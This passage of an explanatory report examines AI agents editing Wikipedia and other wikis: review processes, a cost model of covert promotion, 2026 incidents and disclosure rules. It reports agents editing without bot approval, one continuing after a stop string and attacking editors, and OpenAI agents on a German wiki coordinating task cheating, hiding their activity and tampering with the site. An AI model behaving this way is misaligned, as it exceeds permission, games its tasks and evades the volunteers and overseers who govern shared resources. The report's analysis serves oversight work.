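# Governing AI agents that edit Wikipedia and other open knowledge bases

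## How open knowledge bases take edits, and what AI agents change

An open knowledge base is a reference work that almost anyone can edit. The best known is Wikipedia, an online encyclopedia that began in 2001 and now has more than 67 million articles in some 300 languages, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, a report for the news site The Record. Wikidata, a database of structured facts, and OpenStreetMap, a map of the world, work similarly. Each is a knowledge commons, which is a body of knowledge that many people maintain under common rules and that anyone may use. Reading does not wear out a commons, but careless or self-serving edits damage it, and the people who maintain it have to find and repair the damage themselves.

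Open editing has always attracted people who want a product, a client or a cause to look good. Wikipedia's editors say that an editor has a conflict of interest when an outside role or relationship gives them a reason to favour a subject. Until recently, anyone with such an interest had to research, write and defend each change by hand, or pay somebody else to do it. AI agents can now do most of that work. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as researching and saving edits, with little or no human approval of each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its instructions, and an operator-set goal is an aim the operator gives it. Some operator-set goals, such as repairing broken links, suit the site, but others, such as keeping a lawsuit out of the opening paragraph of a company's article, conflict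 with its aims.

Wikipedia developed its defences against people, who have limited time and lose something when an account with a long history disappears. AI agents are harder to defend against because each attempt takes almost no effort or money, and a new account can replace a blocked one within minutes.

### From saving an edit to blocking an account

Suppose someone adds a paragraph to the English Wikipedia article on a software company, calling it the market leader and citing a trade magazine. When they publish the edit, an edit filter, software that checks each edit against set conditions, may log the change, attach a warning or tag to it, or stop it. If no filter stops it, readers of most articles see the new paragraph immediately. Administrators "protect" some pages by restricting editing to accounts with certain rights, but on an ordinary page, any review by other editors happens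 after the text is published.

The edit now appears in a public list of the latest changes. Editors use this list to correct mistakes and revert vandalism, according to Wikipedia's help page on recent changes. Volunteers called patrollers review new pages or recent edits, with help from bots. On Wikipedia, a bot is a program that makes changes without further human decisions once its operator has launched it. One of them, ClueBot NG, has used machine learning to find and undo likely vandalism since 2010. But a favourable paragraph with a working citation doesn't look like vandalism, so it will probably pass these bots and go unchecked until a person notices it, such as a patroller or an editor who has put the article on a personal watchlist.

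Any editor who finds the paragraph promotional can revert it, which means restoring the earlier version. The person who added the paragraph can then object on the article's talk page, where editors discuss sources and wording until they reach some agreement. If the two sides keep undoing each other's work instead, they are edit warring. English Wikipedia allows an editor no more than three reverts on a page within 24 hours, and breaking that limit often leads to a block.

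Only administrators can block accounts. They are also volunteers, and other editors choose them in a procedure close to a vote. English Wikipedia has a little over 800 of them. Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, as worded in spring 2024, any user may report a disruptive account with credible evidence, and an administrator then investigates. The administrator is never obliged to block and must give a clear reason for any block. The stated purpose of blocking is to prevent further damage, never to punish, and editors should normally explain the rules to newcomers and warn them first. Exceptions include accounts whose history suggests that they exist solely or mainly to promote a person, company, product, service or organisation. Administrators may block these without warning, usually indefinitely. Blocked users can appeal.

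The difference between a block and a ban matters a good deal for AI agents. A block is a technical measure that prevents a particular account or internet address from editing. A ban formally withdraws a person's right to edit, whatever account they use. Someone who returns under a new name after a ban has broken the rules, but the software will accept the new account's edits until another editor works out who is behind it. Several accounts that one controller runs to deceive other editors are called sockpuppets. Once editors have recognised an account as a banned user's, anyone may revert its edits without giving a further reason, and administrators can delete the pages it created unless other people have substantially edited them.

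Recognition depends on evidence, and the policy requires administrators to be able to justify a block from material visible on Wikipedia. Private evidence of undisclosed paid editing, such as an email that ties an account to a client, goes to a smaller group of trusted users, including CheckUsers, who can compare accounts' technical records. The rule protects editors from secret accusations, but it also means that an ordinary administrator looking at our software company's paragraph has to judge from the edits and can seldom see who wanted them.

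The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, plays little part in this sequence. It runs the servers, sets the terms of use and employs trust and safety staff, but it does not write the articles. In evidence to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, the Foundation described a community of nearly 300,000 volunteers across its projects who do most of the moderation, write and enforce the policies and settle disputes about them. PEN America's *The Wikimedia Foundation's Crucial Spot on the Frontlines of the Disinformation War* describes the same division of labour, with volunteers reviewing edits as they arrive, administrators investigating and blocking, and the Foundation in support. Unpaid people therefore do nearly all the work of dealing with a bad edit, and their time is limited.

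### Why a favourable article is worth money

Experiments show that Wikipedia articles change what people do outside Wikipedia. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a survey of research on the encyclopedia, describes an experiment in which researchers improved a randomly chosen set of articles about small European cities. Tourism to those cities rose relative to a control group whose articles were left unchanged. Another team improved randomly selected articles about scientific studies. The studies mentioned in those articles tended to gain citations, and later papers tended to describe them in language the articles had shaped. Because the articles were chosen at random, the prior fame of a city or a study cannot explain the difference.

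Both experiments tested fuller articles rather than slanted ones, so the commercial value of a slanted article remains an inference, though a fairly safe one. If a better description brings visitors to a town, a local hotel owner has a reason to care how it reads. US federal courts have also relied on Wikipedia to establish facts in hundreds of opinions, according to 2009 work cited in the same survey. Companies have long been willing to pay for Wikipedia entries. In 2006, a market researcher in Pennsylvania founded a business to write them for firms.

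Search engines multiply Wikipedia's audience. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared ordinary Google results, Google's AI-written summaries (AI Overviews), and Search GPT, a search system built on a language model. Wikipedia was the most cited site in all three, appearing for 81% of queries in the ordinary results, 28% in AI Overviews and 49% in Search GPT. In Search GPT, it appeared for 74% of music queries but only 35% of business queries, the lowest share of any topic and the one a promoter would look at first. A company's article thus reaches fewer searchers than the averages suggest, though few other pages could match a citation in about a third of business queries.

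*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) counted citations instead of queries. AI search engines cited English Wikipedia 1,189 times, or 3.6% of the total. That was slightly more than the 3.3% for PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers. Wikipedia's percentage is small because an answer usually cites many sites, and no single site has a large share.

AI developers also use Wikipedia's text as training data, so a flattering claim that is still online when a developer copies the site may influence a model even after editors delete it. Visits from AI bots have grown while human traffic has fallen by eight percent, according to AFP's 2026 report *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, which is based on an interview with Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales. Wikipedia's readers can see a warning banner above an article, open its talk page or correct the text, but people who get the same information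 from a chatbot usually see none of that, which makes them less able to object to a promoter's claim.

### Poor text, missing permission and hidden interests

Arguments about AI on Wikipedia often run together three different problems.

One objection is that machine-written text is poor. Language models invent facts and references, and they tend to use promotional phrasing. Wales told AFP that newer models invent less but that the fault remains "very, very bad", and that Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly because "you can't really trust it enough". English Wikipedia's editors took a similar view in March 2026, when they prohibited the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content, except to copyedit one's own writing or translate from other language editions. Where this objection rests on accuracy, it weakens as models get better at checking their sources.

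Wikipedia's bot policy, as worded in spring 2024, also requires a bot's operator to get approval for each task and holds the operator responsible for repairing any damage the bot does. An AI agent that saves its own edits fits the policy's definition of a bot. Any administrator may summarily block an automated account that lacks approval, even if its edits are accurate. These rules exist because bots can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a malfunction can do severe harm. Several agents in 2026 had no such approval. One was TomWikiAssist, whose operator called its ban an "overreaction" in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*. Others were OpenAI agents that, as Greig reported, tried to edit without the required disclosure and approval.

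An agent can also serve a hidden interest. For example, the software company's marketing department secretly tells an agent to improve the article. The agent adds two genuine awards, moves a data breach from the opening paragraph to a section near the end, and replaces a critical newspaper report with a milder one about the same events. Every sentence is true and has a reliable source, so a patroller who checks each citation will find nothing wrong. But the article is now worse, because the selection of material serves the company. If an employee pastes in the agent's text by hand, the rules on bots do not apply, because no bot made the edit.

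Competent text solves only the problem of poor writing. An agent that edits accurately may still lack approval, and its operator may still have a hidden interest. Better text makes that interest harder to detect, because clumsy praise and bad references are what gave many promoters away. Editors can compare text with its sources, and once they know that an account is automated, they can look up whether it has approval. But most of the evidence of whether an operator stands to gain from an edit is in contracts, emails and payment records that Wikipedia's editors never see.

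### The promoter's choice

A simple model shows why cheap attempts change the problem. Let s be the chance that a promotional edit survives, v the value of a surviving edit to the promoter, c the cost of making an attempt, and l the further loss if editors catch it. The promoter pays c every time, earns v with probability s, and loses l with probability 1 − s. The expected profit from one attempt is

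profit = s·v − c − (1 − s)·l.

Setting the profit to zero and collecting the terms in s gives s·(v + l) = c + l, and so

break-even survival rate = (c + l) / (v + l).

This is the share of promotional edits that must escape removal for the promoter to cover the costs. If the true survival rate is higher, promotion is profitable. The figures below are invented and only illustrate how the formula behaves.

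| Invented case | v | c | l | Break-even survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paid-editing firm | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | about 45% |
| AI agent with disposable accounts | 1,000 | 5 | 5 | about 1% |
| The same agent, when each attempt costs 100 more | 1,000 | 105 | 5 | about 11% |
| The same agent, when exposure also brings down another article worth 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,005 | about 50% |

If a wiki's patrollers remove 95 of every 100 promotional edits, which would be an impressive record, the human firm loses an average of 445 per attempt and gives up, while the agent's operator makes a profit of about 40 per attempt. After a thousand attempts on different articles, the operator has made about 40,000, 50 promotional edits are still standing, and volunteers have removed the other 950 without pay. Patrollers had to catch about 55 edits in 100 to make the human firm unprofitable, but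 they have to catch more than 99 in 100 to do the same to the agent's operator.

The same calculation applies to a promoter who wants only one article and keeps trying until an edit survives. At a survival rate of 5%, that takes 20 attempts on average. The agent's operator spends 100, including 95 on the 19 failures, for a result worth 1,000. The firm would spend 9,900. In practice, repeated attempts on one page are less likely to work, because editors who have removed the same claim four times start watching for it, and an administrator may protect the page. An operator with many clients can avoid this problem by spreading the attempts out.

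Any mechanism that deters promotion has to lower s, raise c or raise l. Patrolling and the detection of promotional or machine-written text lower s. Requirements that a newcomer must meet before editing, such as prior approval or proof of identity, raise c. Blocking an account raises l, but only by what a replacement costs, which may be close to nothing for an agent. The loss is larger if editors can link the operator's accounts. In the last row of the table, a single failed edit leads investigators to one other article by the same operator, which is enough to push the break-even rate above the human firm's. An operator who keeps every account separate escapes this loss, so the deterrent depends heavily on how well investigators can link accounts. Disclosure rules do little to deter a promoter who intends to hide, but they give editors and the Foundation grounds for a penalty once someone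 proves a breach. Identifying the operator also raises l, since a named firm can lose its clients.

The model counts a removed edit as a pure loss for the agent's operator, which overstates the editors' success. An edit that stands for a month before removal has had a month of readers and may have ended up in some developer's copy of the site. If a removed edit earns 20 before it disappears (again an invented number), the operator makes a net 10 on each one and would profit even if every edit were eventually removed. So it matters how quickly editors remove promotion, as well as how much of it they remove.

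Adding a cost to every attempt can also deter volunteers more than promoters. An extra cost of 50 per attempt would raise the agent's break-even rate from about 1% to about 6%, which a promoter could easily accept. A volunteer who wants to correct the date of a battle earns nothing from the edit, so 50 is probably too much.

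## AI agents found editing wikis in 2026

Between March and October 2026, volunteers, independent researchers and the Wikimedia Foundation found AI agents editing wikis without permission. Two suspected agents worked on English Wikipedia, each from a single account. A much larger group of agents filled a nearly abandoned German wiki with notes to one another. The Foundation later found traces on its own sites of what it believes were agents from the same company.

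### TomWikiAssist

The account TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia in the first week of March, according to *TomWikiAssist*, an article in the newsletter The Wikipedian that gives the fullest history of the case. The agent behind the account used Claude, Anthropic's language model, and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own. It wrote mostly about AI safety and long-term forecasting. Its new articles covered Long Bets, a website for wagers about the distant future; Constitutional AI, a way of training a model to correct its answers against written principles; and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method, so the agent was writing about the maker of its model, though there is no sign that anyone asked for that article.

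The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, which develops AI software for financial modelling. Jacobs spoke to 404 Media, which broke the story at the end of March in *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. According to ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026), which retells that report, Jacobs first asked the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. After several edits Jacobs stopped checking its work in detail, and thought some of the resulting articles quite strange. Gizmodo quotes Jacobs as explaining that "there was a bunch of important stuff missing from wikipedia". This goal was about as loose as an operator can set. It specified no client or wording, and the agent picked its own subjects and saved its changes without approval.

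Accounts differ on how long the agent edited before anyone objected. The agent claimed on its blog to have been "editing for weeks", and Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* repeated this as fact. But The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) both date the account's first edits to the first week of March. Patrollers flagged it on 6 March, which would mean it had been active for six days at most. The agent is the only source for the earlier start, and language models can get durations wrong, as they can references.

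Patrollers review every new article on English Wikipedia, and a volunteer called SecretSpectre thought a new article on Long Bets read like the output of a language model. The article was a competent summary, and its formatting would have got it past a casual reviewer but not an expert. Other editors had already accepted some changes from the account that wrote it. When SecretSpectre asked, the account replied that it was an AI agent and had not applied for bot approval. The agent then added a notice to its user page, repeating this information and taking responsibility for the accuracy of its sources. It also said that it checked citations against databases of scholarly papers.

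The agent's explanation for skipping approval changed. On Wikipedia, it said it had acted on a plausible interpretation of the rules. Later, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), it admitted that it disliked how slow the approval process was. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but if the later explanation is right, the agent had found the rule and edited without approval anyway.

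Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. This was the easiest reason to justify, because it did not depend on whether the articles were accurate.

An editor had also posted a stop string on the talk page, a sequence of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude and should make an agent that reads it stop responding. The agent did stop responding. Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk pages, so less than a week later Lebleu came back to ask what the account had been for. The agent gave a long answer a day later and volunteered the full name of the person it said was its operator.

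Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing another user's real identity, but the rule assumes that a person does the revealing. When an agent named its own operator, nobody could say who was responsible. Editors also could not tell from the talk page whether the name was correct, since an agent could have falsely named someone else, such as a rival.

Another editor posted the stop string again, and this time the agent carried on. Gizmodo reports only that the string failed, while The Wikipedian says it worked once and then failed. The accounts are consistent if Gizmodo was describing the second attempt, which is the one the agent complained about. An editor who searched the project's public code history found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. The first attempt stopped the agent for a few days at most, and even that is less certain than The Wikipedian suggests,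 because the block came at about the same time and an agent with no question to answer might have gone quiet anyway.

The agent responded in a new section of its talk page, where it accused an editor of incivility for using the word "clanker", a slur for robots, and of harassment for posting the stop string. It treated the questions about its operator as attacks on a private individual. The block kept it off the noticeboard where editors file such complaints, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file one on its behalf. It then lost access to its talk page as well.

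TomWikiAssist's blog post *The Interrogation* (2026), dated 12 March, calls the block fair but objects to what followed, particularly Lebleu's question about whether "Bryan" had told the agent to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to do so itself. The agent called this a question about agency and said it had nothing to do with policy. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, the operator is responsible in either case, but editors had a practical reason to ask, since only the operator could switch the agent off. The post leaves out the conduct complaint. The agent also wrote about the stop string on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

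Jacobs "might have suggested" that the agent blog about its experience, Jacobs told 404 Media. The posts are therefore poor evidence of what an agent does unprompted after a ban, though many readers took them as a sign that the agent had a grievance. Jacobs objected to the editors' attempts to identify the operator and to their use of the stop string.

The articles themselves did little damage, and most of the burden on volunteers came from the arguments about them. Editors had been discussing AI agents in a separate thread since mid-February, and by the time The Wikipedian wrote about it, the thread had more than 140 comments from over 36 people. Some thought the existing rule against bot-like editing already covered agents. Others replied that an agent can edit at a human pace, as this one did, and would then never trigger a rule written for fast bots. One participant pointed out that it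 hardly mattered whether TomWikiAssist was a real agent or a person pretending to be one, because editors would have to respond the same way.

According to ForkLog, Lebleu thought Wikipedia had been lucky that this agent worked in the open. In Lebleu's view, other agents have good reason to hide, because disclosing what they are leads to a ban. Lebleu had also proposed the March guideline that prohibits most model-written text. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* quotes Lebleu as saying that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

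### HermeneuticMind

On 19 March, editors flagged a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, at the Administrators' Noticeboard. The Wikipedian reports briefly that the account was making model-written edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which hide the source of traffic by routing it through household internet connections. It stopped editing when it attracted attention, and an administrator blocked it.

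Nobody has identified HermeneuticMind's operator or goal, and the evidence that it was an agent at all is thin. A person pasting in chatbot text through the same proxies would have looked identical. The proxies do suggest that somebody took some trouble to hide where the edits came from, which Jacobs had not done. HermeneuticMind also never argued, so editors had only its edits and a set of proxy addresses to work with. They had learned TomWikiAssist's model, software and operator's name within days because it was talkative.

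### The agents on DseWiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* describes it as a 25-year-old site with about 20 edits in the decade before 2026. OpenAI ran the agents, apparently to test them on technical questions. They were meant to read the public web, but they also wrote to it. tbreak (2026) dates their first attempt to edit a cluster of German wikis to 11 May and their first success to 24 May.

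By June, the agents were writing to each other on the wiki's pages and pooling their answers. Their messages included tips for cheating on the tasks and for hiding the agents' behaviour. Four researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale and the former trader Cormac Slade Byrd, found the messages in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters report by Seetharaman and Satter, made their findings public on 4 September. Von Arx thought it extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted the agents to do any of this. OpenAI had set them the goal of answering the questions, and the wiki happened to be a useful place to leave notes.

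Published counts of the edits range from 15,000 to 18,000. Reuters reported more than 15,000. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the researchers identified about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined, roughly 17,000 of them suspected agent edits on DseWiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) attributed all 18,000 to DseWiki. The best figure for DseWiki is probably 17,000. Reports also give different durations, either six weeks from the first successful edit or two months from the first attempt, but both periods end in early July.

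The agents made 17,000 edits in six weeks, or about 400 a day. Checking each edit for one minute would have taken nearly seven hours a day, on a site that had previously needed attention about twice a year. Ars Technica also reports that the agents used 3,700 different names, or about five edits per name. If a wiki's main sanction is to block the offending name, it will mostly be blocking names that have already made most of their edits.

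The site's moderator started deleting pages in June. The agents responded by making backup pages, and one posted on 19 June that the deletions seemed to be in alphabetical order. Some messages were about attacking the wiki or impersonating its moderators. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, considered the tampering attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed that description.

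Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity ended abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, the operator was able to stop the agents at once, after weeks of deletions had failed to do so.

No single kind of evidence would have been enough to attribute the edits to OpenAI. About half of the names suggested a connection with the company, but anyone could have chosen a name like "OpenAIResearcher". The researchers traced 98.5% of the suspected edits to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other customers. They also found traffic from the service that fetches web pages for ChatGPT. The messages came at superhuman speed and dealt with the sort of questions AI companies use in tests. OpenAI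 then confirmed that the agents were its own.

That confirmation came only after a news story. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI did not say when it had found out, called the episode an instance of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such incidents. The European Commission said it had received an incident report from the company but would not say when. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the worst. Those reports go to a regulator, however, so they are of little use to the moderator of a small wiki who is trying to work out where 400 edits a day are coming from.

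Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more sites that agents had edited in the week after the report. One was a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. According to Fortune (2026), agents made close to 30 edits there between May and July and left links to help each other with tasks. That is roughly one edit every three days, a pace that would look normal on almost any small wiki.

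### The Wikimedia Foundation's investigation

After these reports, the Wikimedia Foundation searched its own sites for similar activity, concentrating on agents that OpenAI might have run. Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, published the results on 5 October. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes her statement at length.

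The Foundation found the agents' edits to its wikis and published a list of them. The edits were saved on pages that general readers do not see, although some news coverage gave the impression that they never went through. Almost all were tests in sandboxes, where editors can practise without affecting an article. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the Foundation believes that these were "potentially malicious" attempts to misuse it. None of the edits had bot approval.

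Agents also tried and failed to compromise Etherpad, a shared note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts for volunteers. Other agents left notes there about their tasks but, unlike the agents on DseWiki, did not go on to coordinate. The Foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

Most of the activity was reading. The agents sent millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata and the media archive Wikimedia Commons, and ran hundreds of thousands of searches on the Wikidata Query Service, a tool for searching Wikidata's facts. The Foundation said this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the query service on 13 May. During the outage, half of all outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

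It remains uncertain whether the agents were OpenAI's and whether they contributed to the outage. The Foundation believes they were OpenAI's, but *Wikimedia und OpenAI-Agenten* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that the company had not confirmed this by mid-October and said only that it was analysing the activity with the Foundation. OpenAI's own inquiry had not been able to verify that its agents played a part in the outage. The outage came two days after the first attempts to edit the German wikis, but the timing is very weak evidence because bots of all kinds were already straining the Foundation's servers. In 2025, the Foundation had attributed 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic to bots.

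The Foundation complained about the effort of investigating the activity and tracing its source, and asked AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify. OpenAI says its own review of 50 petabytes of records for unintended agent activity costs more than $500,000 a day, as Bot Mutiny also reports. A wiki investigating agent activity has far less money and no access to those records.

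### How the agents came to light

The time from an agent's first known activity to its exposure ranged from days to months.

| Case | What exposed it | Who found it | Time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TomWikiAssist | Prose style, then its own admission | A patroller | Less than a week |
| HermeneuticMind | Model-written edits and ignored warnings | Wikipedia editors | Unknown |
| DseWiki | A flood of edits, then the content of the messages | The moderator, then outside researchers | Weeks for the moderator, about three months for the researchers |
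| Chemistry wiki | Links left for other agents | Outside researchers | Up to four months |
| Wikimedia's sites | A search that followed news reports | The Foundation | Nearly five months after the May traffic |

Prose style was the fastest way to detect an agent, partly because TomWikiAssist chose to write new articles, and patrollers read all of those. If a promoter asks an agent to add two favourable sentences to an old article, patrollers may not read them, and anyone who does has much less text to judge the style by.

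The agent's admission then turned a suspicion into grounds for a block. Without it, SecretSpectre would have had only an article that sounded machine-written, and the account could have denied everything. A promoter's agent would presumably have instructions to do so.

The moderator noticed the agents on DseWiki because they made thousands of edits on a dormant site. That many edits would stand out less on English Wikipedia, and a promoter needs only one well-placed edit per client. The chemistry wiki suggests that infrequent edits can go unreported for a long time.

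Outside researchers had two advantages on DseWiki that they would lack when looking for covert promotion on Wikipedia. The agents called themselves agents in their messages, and the wiki's server logs were public, whereas Wikipedia reserves accounts' technical records for CheckUsers. The first discovery also showed the researchers what to look for elsewhere, and further sites turned up within days. This is the linking effect from the break-even calculation. It worked here because thousands of agents had left similar messages in different places, but an agency's edits for a hotel, a software company and a dentist may have nothing so obvious in common.

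Nobody has shown that any of these agents was promoting a product or a client. Jacobs wanted gaps filled, OpenAI's agents were looking for answers to test questions, and HermeneuticMind's purpose is unknown. The cases therefore show a good deal about what agents can do on a wiki and how volunteers respond, but not how common covert promotion is. The number of agents caught depends on both how many are at work and what share of them editors detect. Editors reported two suspected agents on English Wikipedia in March, which would mean about four were at work if editors were catching half of them, or about 200 if they were catching one in a hundred. In the second case, most of the undetected agents would be those with the strongest reasons to avoid detection.

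## Rules that make interested editors disclose

Editors can rarely tell from an edit whether the person who made it stood to gain, so Wikipedia asks editors to disclose their interests. It does this through a volunteer-written guideline and a clause in the Wikimedia Foundation's terms of use, which bind everyone who edits.

### The guideline and the terms

Under Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline, people should avoid directly editing articles about themselves, their employers or their clients. Instead, they post the change they want on the article's talk page, with a tag that adds the request to a queue. An uninvolved editor then checks the sources and accepts, alters or declines the request. According to the guideline, editors usually accept requests they can verify. People with a conflict should submit new articles through Articles for Creation, where volunteers review drafts before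 publication, and should not review drafts on subjects where they have a conflict.

The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, describes a summer intern at the US Commerce Department who asked how to edit the article about the department. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline strongly discourages that, but an employee can leave notes and links on the article's talk page. According to the conflict of interest noticeboard, where editors report suspected conflicts, people connected to a subject may still make uncontroversial edits themselves, and nobody should use an allegation of conflict as a "trump card" in a dispute about content.

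The Wikimedia Foundation added its clause in June 2014, after the exposure of Wiki-PR, a firm that secretly edited for clients. The Register's *Wikipedia insists paid editors reveal their bits in public* (2014) reported that editors must disclose their employer, client and affiliation for "any contribution for which you receive, or expect to receive, compensation". If a software company hires a public relations agency, for example, an agency employee who edits has to name both. Editors can disclose this on their user page, on the talk page or in the edit summary, the short note that accompanies each change. The Foundation amended the terms again in 2023 to require anyone who advertises Wikipedia editing services on another site to list the accounts they use there.

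An employee who discloses an interest and then rewrites the company's article follows the terms of use but not the conflict-of-interest guideline. An employee who requests even a small change on the talk page without mentioning the job breaks the terms, because they also require disclosure for paid comments on talk pages.

The clause covers all paid edits, even neutral or helpful ones. The Signpost (2014) predicted that the Foundation would have to enforce it selectively to avoid catching well-meaning editors. Each Wikimedia project may replace the clause with its own rule. In Wikimedia Commons' *Requests for comment/Alternative paid contribution disclosure policy* (2014), posted on the day the terms changed, an editor proposed that the media archive require no disclosure, partly because its content is not expected to be neutral. Commons then adopted its own policy. An agent that uploads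 a client's product photographs to Commons and inserts them into Wikipedia articles is therefore subject to two sets of rules.

Disclosure helps volunteers decide what to check. A patroller who knew a company had paid for an edit would verify the citations and also look for information the edit had moved or removed, such as the data breach in the earlier example.

The rules also give honest firms a legitimate way to work. Bill Beutler, a consultant who last edited a client's article directly in 2011, wrote in The Signpost (2019) that the 2014 clause was the best endorsement a rule-abiding consultant could have asked for. In the month the clause was introduced, he had helped to organise a statement in which ten large public relations agencies promised to follow Wikipedia's rules. However, the rules do not identify editors who stay silent, so someone else has to find them and prove they were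 paid.

### How disclosed requests fare

Figures on requests are scarce, and most come from firms that sell help with the process. In 2019, Beutler thought volunteers were largely keeping up with the queue. By mid-2026, *BINK Quarterly* (2026), the newsletter of his firm, Beutler Ink, reported that edit requests and proposals for new articles were at or near record levels and harder than ever to get through. The firm thinks companies have noticed how much AI systems draw on Wikipedia. It gives no counts or waiting times, and it benefits if clients believe they need an expert. Earlier in 2026, Beutler Ink had won the community's support for adding a short summary of each request to the queue, along with a marker showing whether a volunteer is already reviewing it.

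Lumino's *Why we're pulling back the curtain on AfC* gives better numbers for new articles. Lumino, another agency in the same business, audited 1,009 drafts from late 2025. Reviewers approved 27% of all drafts, but only 15% of those about businesses and 6% of those about technology companies. The sample leaves out drafts that reviewers rejected at first glance as too poor, so the true approval rates are lower. It also includes submitters whether or not they disclosed an interest, so it doesn't show whether disclosure helps or hurts. Reviewers most often declined a draft because its subject was not notable enough for an article, which disclosing the client doesn't change.

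In the audit, 11 of the 219 reviewers handled about 40% of the sampled drafts, averaging about 37 each. Reviewers raised concerns about model-written text in 16% of drafts, and 40% of the drafts about technology businesses showed signs of it.

Lumino reports that some disreputable vendors watch the queue for rejected drafts and offer their services to the companies behind them. The noticeboard's *Archive 203* contains a similar allegation, that a new account began editing an article after a public relations employee had disclosed an interest and failed to get changes to it accepted. That is a single accusation, but a public queue that shows which companies were rejected clearly helps anyone selling undisclosed editing to find customers.

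Longer requests also take volunteers more time to review. Wikipedia's *Guide to effective COI edit requests*, an advice essay by volunteers, warns that an edit twice as large can take four times as long to review. At that rate, a four-paragraph request would take as long as 16 one-paragraph requests. A human consultant has some reason to keep a request short, since writing it takes time. An AI agent can produce a four-page request as easily as a two-line one while still disclosing everything the terms require.

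### An agent told to "improve coverage of our field"

Suppose a company that makes warehouse software tells an AI agent to "improve coverage of our field" on Wikipedia. The agent adds the company as an example to five articles, on subjects such as inventory management and barcode scanning, and cites the trade press. Nobody told it to mention the company. The current rules were written for people, so applying them to these edits takes some interpretation.

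The agent itself earns nothing, so the payment that matters is the salary of the employee who set it to work. The terms apply if getting Wikipedia edited was part of that employee's job. If an outside agency ran the agent, its fee counts too. The company's fee to the model's developer does not count, because it covers any kind of writing, like a word processor subscription. A founder who runs the agent in their free time is a harder case under the terms because no one is paying for the edits, but the founder clearly has a conflict of interest under the guideline.

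Beutler Ink's *Paid Editing on Wikipedia* warns companies that a friend or colleague acquires a conflict of interest as soon as the company asks for an edit, even with no financial stake. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that edits at a company's request has the company's conflict, whatever the request says.

The duty to disclose most naturally falls on the employee or agency that launched the agent, since a program has no legal capacity to accept terms of use. The agent can post the notice for them, but the terms require it to name the employer and the client. A notice like the one on TomWikiAssist's user page would omit that information.

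The company might reply that it never asked for promotion, and the Wikimedia Foundation's *FAQ on paid contributions without disclosure* gives this argument some support. Under the FAQ, a professor whose university pays for edits about the university must disclose the payment, but a professor on an ordinary salary need not disclose if the university merely encourages contributions without more specific instructions. The instruction "Improve coverage of our field" sounds rather like general encouragement.

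The comparison is weak, though, because the professor is paid to teach and do research and can ignore the encouragement. The company started the agent to get edits, and the agent would have made none otherwise. A closer human case is Microsoft's 2007 offer to pay Rick Jelliffe, a software engineer, to edit articles on two competing document standards. Microsoft said it wanted "more balance" and would not review his changes. Under the terms in force since 2014, Jelliffe would have had to disclose the payment, however much freedom Microsoft gave him. The same should apply to an agent's operator. But the FAQ does not mention agents, and a company that wanted to avoid disclosure would have good reason to keep its instructions vague and let the agent work out the rest.

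Suppose an agency runs the agent and leaves the client's name out of its instructions. The agency supplies ten trade articles praising the client and tells the agent to use them where relevant. When an editor asks on the talk page whether anyone is paying for the edits, the agent can truthfully answer that it knows of no client. Editors can also make the reverse mistake and infer a client where there is none. TomWikiAssist's article on Constitutional AI suggests that an edit favouring a company is poor evidence that the company ordered it.

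If the warehouse company followed both rules, it would post five requests and name itself in each. An editor could then see that one company wanted a mention in five articles at once and judge the campaign as a whole. Otherwise, five patrollers, each looking at one unexplained sentence, would have no reason to connect the edits.

### Account, operator or beneficiary

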